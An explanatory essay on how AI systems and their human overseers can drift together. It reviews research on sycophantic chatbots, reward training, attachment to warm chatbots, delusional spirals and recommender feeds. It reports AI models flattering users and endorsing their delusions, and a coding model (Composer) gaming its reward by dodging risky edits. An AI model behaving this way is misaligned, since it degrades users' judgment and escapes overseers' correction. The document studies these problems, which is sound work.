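# How human overseers and the AI systems they oversee can drift together

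## What it means for overseers and AI systems to drift together

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers. After release, people use the assistants every day, and some of their reactions go into training the next version. The assistants may in turn shape the people who judge them. Co-drift happens when an AI system's behaviour or values shift together with the standards of the people judging it, and each shift influences the other. This matters because human judgment is also one of the main ways to find out that an AI system has gone wrong.

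Suppose a team of six oversees a writing assistant. About once a month, engineers offer a new version, and the team compares its answers with the current version's and approves it if they like it at least as well. When someone pastes in a business plan, the first version goes straight to the weak points. The second adds a kind word first, the fifth opens with a whole paragraph of kind words, and by the twelfth the weak points take up only a sentence near the end. The team approved each version for a decent reason, such as that it was friendlier or less pedantic. Meanwhile, they have been using the assistant all day, and this has changed how they hear its answers. If they saw the first version again, they might well call it rude. The assistant may really have improved, or they may just have got used to it. They can't settle this by relying on their own judgment, because that may have changed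 too.

Something similar happened in public in 2025, but much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before release, the results of the prepared tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some in-house experts, who talk at length with each candidate model in what the company calls "vibe checks", reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update on 25 April, then began to withdraw it on 28 April.

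The change to GPT-4o came all at once, and some people could still notice it. If OpenAI had made the same change in twelve small steps, with the testers using each version daily, it is not clear that anyone would have felt something was off. Even after a single large change, that feeling is hard to trust. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes how hard it can be to pin down what is wrong with an odd model, and how risky it feels to rely on qualitative judgment.

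The six people on the imaginary team are overseers. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves to check or correct an AI system, including an ordinary user who clicks thumbs-down, a paid rater, an operator running a product on the model, a developer or a regulator. An overseer's standard is the level or criterion by which they call an output good, acceptable or alarming. A baseline is a reference that does not move with the AI and so can reveal change. A printout of the first version's answers would be a baseline for how the assistant behaved, but not for how good that behaviour was, because the six would now judge the printout by standards that have since changed.

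Exposure means contact with AI output, either directly or through text and speech that AI has shaped. A colleague who never opens the assistant but reads team emails written with its help has some exposure. A warning is a signal that reaches people who can act, early enough for them to correct the problem. OpenAI's testers gave a warning by this definition, but the company overrode it. If a historian compared old transcripts ten years later and found a large change, the finding would be true but too late to count as a warning.

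### How human ratings enter training

A chat model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit acts on another. Strictly speaking, the model learns only when these weights change, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for lay readers. Most of this learning comes from predicting very large amounts of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of behaving, so the developer then has to give it one.

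OpenAI describes two further steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Human ratings are one source of the scores. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and this network can then score far more answers than any group of people could read. The reward model therefore preserves the standard the raters used when they made those choices. If their standard later changes, the AI is unaffected until the developer collects fresh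 ratings. The developer may then train the new standard into the AI without anyone noticing that it differs from the old one.

Human judgment shapes the models in other ways too. OpenAI's reward signals also reflect whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec (the company's document on how its models should behave) and pleases users, and people have to decide how much each of these counts. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People also choose which versions to release, and OpenAI concedes that the vibe checks rest partly on "judgment and taste". A shift in overseers' standards could affect the models at any of these points.

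### How a model can change after release

What users type into a released chatbot ordinarily doesn't change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how the developer trains the model, freezes the weights, evaluates the frozen model and then deploys it. The model changes when the developer repeats this process and releases a new version.

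The interval between versions of a model may range from months to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor updates its model Composer. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights accordingly. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Somebody could in principle still save and examine each version separately, but users are unlikely to experience it as distinct from the one before.

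Under continual learning, a model has no separate versions because its weights change while it is in use. The Oxford group illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of these users are legitimate security professionals or annoyed developers. If CodeBot's weights update toward whatever satisfies users, it will come to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. At the start of 2026, the group judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) likewise treat frozen models as the normal case for AI agents and look for ways to let such agents learn anyway.

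Their answer is memory, which is already widely used. The system stores notes and consults them later, while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews a user's past conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT stores about that person. Anthropic describes a related feature in its assistant Claude, which saves topics during a chat so that the next conversation can start from them. In coding work, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that outlast the text it can handle at one time. Stored notes are easier to undo than changed weights, because a developer can delete a bad document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights.

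Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe these cases with one notation. The system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the user's input and z is the state the system carries forward, including earlier exchanges, stored memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers for every user, every day. Once z changes with experience, a test of the released model no longer shows how the system behaves for every user. Two members of the imaginary team could approve what is nominally the same version while talking to assistants that behave rather differently.

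### What can move in a person

The team member with the landlord might change in several ways after a month of asking the assistant for advice. She might come to believe that the law gives her sixty days to reply, which she can check against the statute. She might come to prefer warm answers to brisk ones, a preference she can't check against anything. Or she might start to treat a confident paragraph with no reference to the law as good enough grounds for a letter to the landlord. Her standard of judgment would then have changed, even if she wants accurate answers as much as she ever did.

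In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline to a state that a person would not typically reach alone. Their category of cognitive drift includes both beliefs and standards, covering what feels plausible, what seems to need checking and what the person regards as adequate evidence. For oversight, it is better to separate the two, because someone with a false belief but a sound standard will give up the belief when good evidence turns up, while someone whose standard has shifted may not recognise the evidence as good. Ratings don't separate them, since a thumbs-up might mean that the user believed the answer, enjoyed it or thought it met their standard.

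Loss of skill is a different problem, though it often comes up in the same discussions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising, and that AI now does much of the work they would practise on. A programmer who has lost her skill may still want bugs found but be unable to find them, while one whose standard has moved can find them but no longer minds them. Training courses might help the first programmer, but they would do little for the second unless the instructors had kept the original standard.

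### Who moves

Sometimes only the AI system drifts, while the flawed metrics used to evaluate it stay the same. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an AI system which starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good scores on "fixed and unreliable metrics". Under this hypothesis, developers correct the misalignment they detect, but the corrected systems can drift again. Systems whose misalignment escapes detection stay in place, so undetected misalignment accumulates over time.

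Sometimes only the human changes. A company could leave a model untouched for a year and see its approval scores rise because users had grown accustomed to it. People also change for reasons unconnected with AI, and a fixed system then falls behind them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that take one set of values or preferences as a static target for this reason, and adds that widely used systems of this sort could hold back change in a society's values by tying people to their old ones. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, object to a similar assumption in workplace guidance, which treats an organisation's values as rules that it can write down once. They argue that generative AI can change those values.

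In co-drift, human overseers and the AI system they oversee both change, and each influences the other. If an assistant and its users changed over the same year for unrelated reasons, that would be coincidence, not co-drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this mutual influence mathematically. Users pick the outputs they prefer, and the developer retrains the model on those outputs, with or without some fixed reference data mixed in. The users' preferences then drift towards what the updated model produces.

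A rising approval score is consistent with all of these arrangements. Telling them apart requires checking the outputs and the judges separately. If today's judges score last year's answers differently from how they were scored at the time, the judging has probably changed. If the AI now answers last year's questions differently, the AI has probably changed. Finding both changes would not show that either caused the other.

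### Whether warning needs someone who has stayed still

"Co-drift" is a convenient label rather than an established term, and several research communities have their own words for parts of it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call the mutual influence between a person and an adaptive AI system "entanglement". Researchers in human–computer interaction use "bidirectional alignment" for people and AI adjusting to one another, and "criteria drift" for users' standards changing as they work with a model's outputs. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) attributes the latter term to Shankar and colleagues. These communities rarely cite one another. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe that psychology, human–computer interaction and the behavioural sciences have led the long-term studies of people using AI, while researchers in language technology, the field closest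 to the models, have mostly evaluated short interactions. The case for a full loop therefore has to combine findings from studies that addressed different questions.

The particular worry is value drift in AI systems. Dakara, in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines value drift as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways nobody intended. On the hopeful view, this drift is among the more manageable dangers because it is gradual, so people have time to notice and correct it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may improve their tests faster than new kinds of misalignment can slip past them. They imagine a country where people turn rebel about once a decade on average, and suggest that its regime might last if it spends a tenth of national income looking for rebels. They guess that the drift hypothesis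 will prove either wrong or unproblematic.

Jackson and colleagues offer a more practical reason for hope. They argue that a model that games its reward is soon found out, because real users with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The engineers saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

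Both arguments depend on a fixed standard. The regime's idea of a rebel never changes, and Cursor had a record of how often Composer edited code, which does not depend on what the engineers have come to find normal. Jackson and colleagues also make their case conditional on the reward capturing what users want, but a reward could do that perfectly while the model was changing what they want. It is much harder to identify an equivalent of the edit rate for drift in candour, deference, or willingness to go along with a bad plan. Somebody has to judge those, and if her standards have drifted along with the AI, the extra time that a slow change gives her won't help her notice it.

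A judge who drifts more slowly than the AI may still see a gap open between them, and a simple numerical model can show how wide it gets. Some changes in a judge are also learning rather than corruption, and philosophers were arguing about how to tell the two apart well before chatbots existed. The question is whether timely warning of gradual drift in an AI system's values depends on a stable human baseline, or whether something else could provide it, such as a frozen copy of an old model or a written statement of how the model should behave.

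## How conversations with AI change people's judgments and attachments

Co-drift can happen only if AI systems change the people who judge them. Researchers have looked for such changes within a single sitting, over four weeks, and in users' own chat logs, some of which cover months. How long the changes last matters for oversight, because a rater can assess next month's model by her old standard only if her judgment has recovered by then.

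### Sad faces and moving dots

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, passed a small human bias through an AI system and back to people. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so every array had a right answer. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants called 53.08% of all the arrays more sad. This bias shrank with practice.

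Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it classified 65.33% of new arrays as more sad. The same network was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so the bias came from the human labels. Those labels leaned slightly towards "sad" and were also noisy, since people had been right only 63% of the time. When a network can't predict a label from the picture, it does best by guessing the more common label. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot created labels with the same 3% lean. A network trained on otherwise correct labels picked up a bias of exactly 3%, while one trained on otherwise random labels classified every array as more sad.

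In the last stage, 50 new people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of arrays more sad. Over the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their own judgment also changed. In the first answers they gave, before seeing the network's answer for that array, they called an average of 56.3% of arrays more sad, and the figure rose from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last.

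When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. A second group, who learned from the first group's answers, called 54.8% of arrays more sad, not significantly different from the first group's rate. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, stayed close to where they had started. The network could have had a larger effect because its answers were more biased, or because people defer more to a machine. Two further conditions suggest that both mattered. Among participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, the "sad" rate rose to 55.28% by the last block. It rose to 54.6% among those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups moved less than the people who saw the network's answers and knew their source.

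Glickman and Sharot could measure this bias only because they knew that half the arrays were sad. Otherwise, a rise to 61% might have meant that the faces were sadder or that people had become better at spotting sadness. In a later experiment, participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing portraits of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. After seeing the portraits, they picked white men 38.20% of the time, up from 32.36%. This task had no known correct answer, so Glickman and Sharot used demographic data about who holds such jobs to argue that the change was a bias. It would be even harder to find a standard for how blunt a writing assistant should be.

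AI influence can also improve judgment. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling right. After practice with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their estimates fell from 15.03 to 13.48 percentage points. After practice with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their estimates became more biased to the right. The two effects were equally large relative to where people had started, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If this holds for chatbots, overseers who are asked whether an AI system has changed them will tend to overlook changes for the worse.

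Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these shifts outlast the experiment.

### Flattery and the sense of being in the right

People can give up a judgment about faces easily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal judgment, people's view of their own conduct. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the poster's conduct 51% of the time.

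Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Across the three experiments, participants who got flattering replies rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than those who got disagreement, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were smallest in the live chats, at about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for willingness to mend things. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery.

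People did not seem to recognise the flattery as a fault. They rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described the model as "objective" or "fair". Developers collect reactions like these as feedback, but a user's approval doesn't show that the conversation left her judgment intact.

One of the experiments varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. In the face task, by contrast, the AI label made people more suggestible. Perhaps people expect a machine to be better than they are at averaging faces but not at settling quarrels. Either way, telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to be a weak defence against its influence.

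These experiments compared flattery with disagreement and included no neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from critical replies making people humbler, rather than from flattery making them surer of themselves. The measurements also all come from a single session, so they can't show whether the effects lasted.

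### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it seeks a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They controlled the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processed text. A multiplier, λ, set the dose. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal (λ = −1) through the unaltered model (λ = 0) to intensely warm (λ = +1). In tests, the model's sycophancy also rose steeply with the dose.

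The researchers ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults in all. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a further survey about a month later. The researchers also randomised whether participants talked about personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Most of the main outcomes were ratings from 0 to 100, and the main comparison was between the warm versions (λ above zero) and the cold ones (λ below zero).

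In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Compared with people who talked to cold versions, those who talked to warm versions were 6.04 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was 5.83 points higher. This sadness grew over the month in every group, and faster with warmer versions, though much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants came to feel less understood by the AI, and the warm versions had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health. About 23% of participants grew more attached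 to the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will follow this pattern.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A developer who adjusted warmth to maximise enjoyment would therefore end up near the dose that also made users most attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unaltered model to the peak.

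The month also changed what people believed about AI. Those who had talked to warm versions gave answers 11.01 points higher when asked how conscious AI assistants seem. Their answers were 4.93 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious and has feelings, although most participants still thought AI has neither consciousness nor feelings. Because no one knows the correct answer, we can't tell which group ended up nearer the truth. The differences still matter for oversight, because someone who thinks an assistant has feelings may judge its complaints, or its reluctance to be switched off, by a different standard.

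These are the best experimental results on change that builds up over weeks. They don't show whether the change lasts after people stop using the AI, because Kirk and colleagues took the final measurements on the last day of use. A single session had no detectable effect a month later on people's wish for AI companionship or their belief that AI is really conscious. Repetition seems to matter, but nobody knows how quickly its effects wear off.

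Other long studies leave the same gap. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, discuss a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use rather than resulted from it. Hopkins and colleagues call for independent studies that follow people for longer.

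### How a careful reasoner can spiral into a false belief

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show that good reasoning would not be enough to prevent such cases. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she changes her confidence exactly as much as each piece of evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

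Suppose she is wondering whether vaccines are safe, and that in fact they are. She starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question, such as the result of a study and a report of a side effect. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
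3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot picked a true fact at random.

Under that assumption, each reply multiplies her odds for the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more replies on the wrong side than on the right are enough to make her over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), hardly any users spiralled. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of them spiralled. The chatbot does not aim to mislead anyone, but if the user leans the wrong way early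 on, she voices the wrong opinion more often, gets more support for it and leans further.

Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false lowers the rate of spiralling, but not to the level of the impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true fact to tell, and the user takes the facts she hears for a fair sample. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support her claim with a true fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

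Another remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. If it flatters her nearly all the time, she usually notices, discounts what it tells her and stays undecided. A chatbot that flatters her less often is harder to deal with because some of its replies are informative. She would be wrong to ignore them all, and in some conversations she trusts the wrong ones. Spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by using evidence strategically, even if the judge knows the strategy.

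Using both remedies together still leaves some risk when π is 0.2 or higher. For a wary user, selected truths are more dangerous than made-up claims, probably because they leave fewer signs of flattery to detect. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

The simulated user learns everything through the chatbot and has no doctor, newspaper or sceptical friend to consult, so the model can't predict how many real people will spiral. But it undermines the idea that an overseer who reasons well and knows about sycophancy is safe.

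### What real chat logs add

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers had a language model label the 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand, finding moderate agreement with the model's labels. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

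This fits the simulation, but it is weak evidence that sycophancy caused the delusions. There was no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who had not been harmed, and their logs might also be full of flattery.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to ask who was influencing whom. They built a statistical model that uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. The model fitted much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it included only users' influence on chatbots. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long.

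The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so the simulation may leave out much of what keeps a real spiral going. A chatbot that agreed less with its users might still keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

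Mehta and colleagues' evidence rests on the order of messages, and they point out that something outside the conversation could have driven both sides. Their labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Still, no other study of real conversations has come closer to showing that a person and a chatbot influence each other. The loop they describe runs through the text of the conversation and doesn't require any change in the model's weights. Starting a new conversation without stored memories would remove the loop's effect on the chatbot, but not its effect on the user.

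It is hard to tell from these logs whether users get free of it by themselves. Most of the people who shared them had come to see what happened as harmful, so at least some had regained enough distance to judge it. People who still believed they had awakened a conscious machine would have had little reason to volunteer for a study of chatbot harms.

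## What recommender systems did to their users' views

Recommender systems choose what people see on social media and video sites, and they have been learning from the people they influence for much longer than chatbots have. A typical recommender predicts which posts a user will click on, watch or share, and ranks those first. The user can react only to what the feed shows, and her reactions become data for the next round of predictions. If the feed has changed her tastes, the next ranking will reflect the change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this circular training can have unexpected results, such as making users behave more alike.

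Researchers have run experiments on recommender systems with thousands of people. Some lasted months, and a few tested whether people's views changed back after the exposure stopped.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked active American users which feed they had been using, then paid them to use one of the two, picked at random, for about seven weeks. This allowed them to run two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

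Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay, which measured the effect of turning the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

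The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. For opinions, positive numbers mean a move toward conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
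| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the exact middle of the group to ahead of about 55% of it. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

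Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Neither this gap nor people's party allegiance changed. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. So a user who checked whether she had been influenced by asking herself which party she supported would have noticed no change, even if her views on the war had moved.

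The change in what people saw was modest too. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for some of the participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Opinions moved mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats hardly changed.

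### Why opinions did not move back

The asymmetry most likely arose because people kept following the accounts they had found. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who did not switch. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. Participants who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

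Gauthier and colleagues then checked what the chronological feed would show people who had switched to the algorithm. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of chronological users who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their original feed.

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of following creators. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months. The most effective encouragement was a series of quizzes that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos. People in the quiz groups ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left on policy than people who had followed non-political creators, though part of this gap came from the non-political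 group moving right. The gap was largest around the 2024 election and smaller by January. Participants kept watching the progressive creators after the payments ended.

The X experiment did not switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back, which weakens the claim in a Nature Asia press release, *Social sciences* (2026), that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. The results for switching the algorithm on and off come from different people, who had chosen their own feeds beforehand. Users of the chronological feed had actively opted for it and were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry between the two results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

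The finding that switching the algorithm off had no effect is well supported on its own. That comparison had three times as many participants, and if seven weeks without the algorithm had undone a shift of 0.12, the change would very probably have shown up. The claim that the algorithm had shifted these people's views in the first place is still an inference.

### What an off-switch test can miss

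Before the X study, the largest experiments on feeds had come from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not change significantly. A companion experiment, described in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

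A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), left the algorithm on but cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. In the study of 23,377 people, none of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

All three experiments took something away from people who had already been using the platform, often for years. Suppose a feed moves its users' opinions by ten points in their first year but no further. Researchers then recruit long-standing users and switch the algorithm off for half of them. If the accounts these users follow keep their opinions where they are, the researchers will find no difference between the two halves, even though the algorithm had earlier moved everyone by ten points. They will have correctly measured the effect of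 switching the algorithm off now, but they can't tell from this what it did earlier.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that the effects of increasing it may not mirror the effects of reducing it. They also say that their design can't measure the effects of earlier Facebook use. The results did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook, but this doesn't rule out such effects, since opinions might shift in the first few months and then stop changing.

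People's views can still change after long exposure, however. Gauthier and colleagues point to an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. This fits their explanation, because someone who leaves the platform also loses the accounts she follows there. Changing what a feed shows can also have an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that used a language model to rerank posts expressing hostility to the other party, and people's feelings towards that party changed.

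*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some moved up posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is a small change, but American polarisation has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Showing people different posts seems able to shift their attitudes back a little, even where turning off a ranking algorithm has no effect.

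### Why the null results still count

The null results may mean that feeds had already done their damage, but they would also appear if feeds had never had much effect. Nyhan and colleagues removed about a third of the like-minded content people saw and could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. They note that political posts make up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees, and that Facebook is a small part of most people's information. Even a large change to the feed may therefore have little effect on what someone hears about politics.

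Better evidence comes from experiments that add exposure. In three experiments, Liu and colleagues showed people a video about gun control or the minimum wage on a copy of YouTube, then let them choose each next video from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations leaned the same way as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. A fourth experiment played fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. In all, 8,883 people took part in the four experiments.

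The slanted recommendations led people to choose more slanted videos, but hardly changed their opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large effect would probably have shown up. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't. But sessions averaged 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have tested the effects of months or years of watching.

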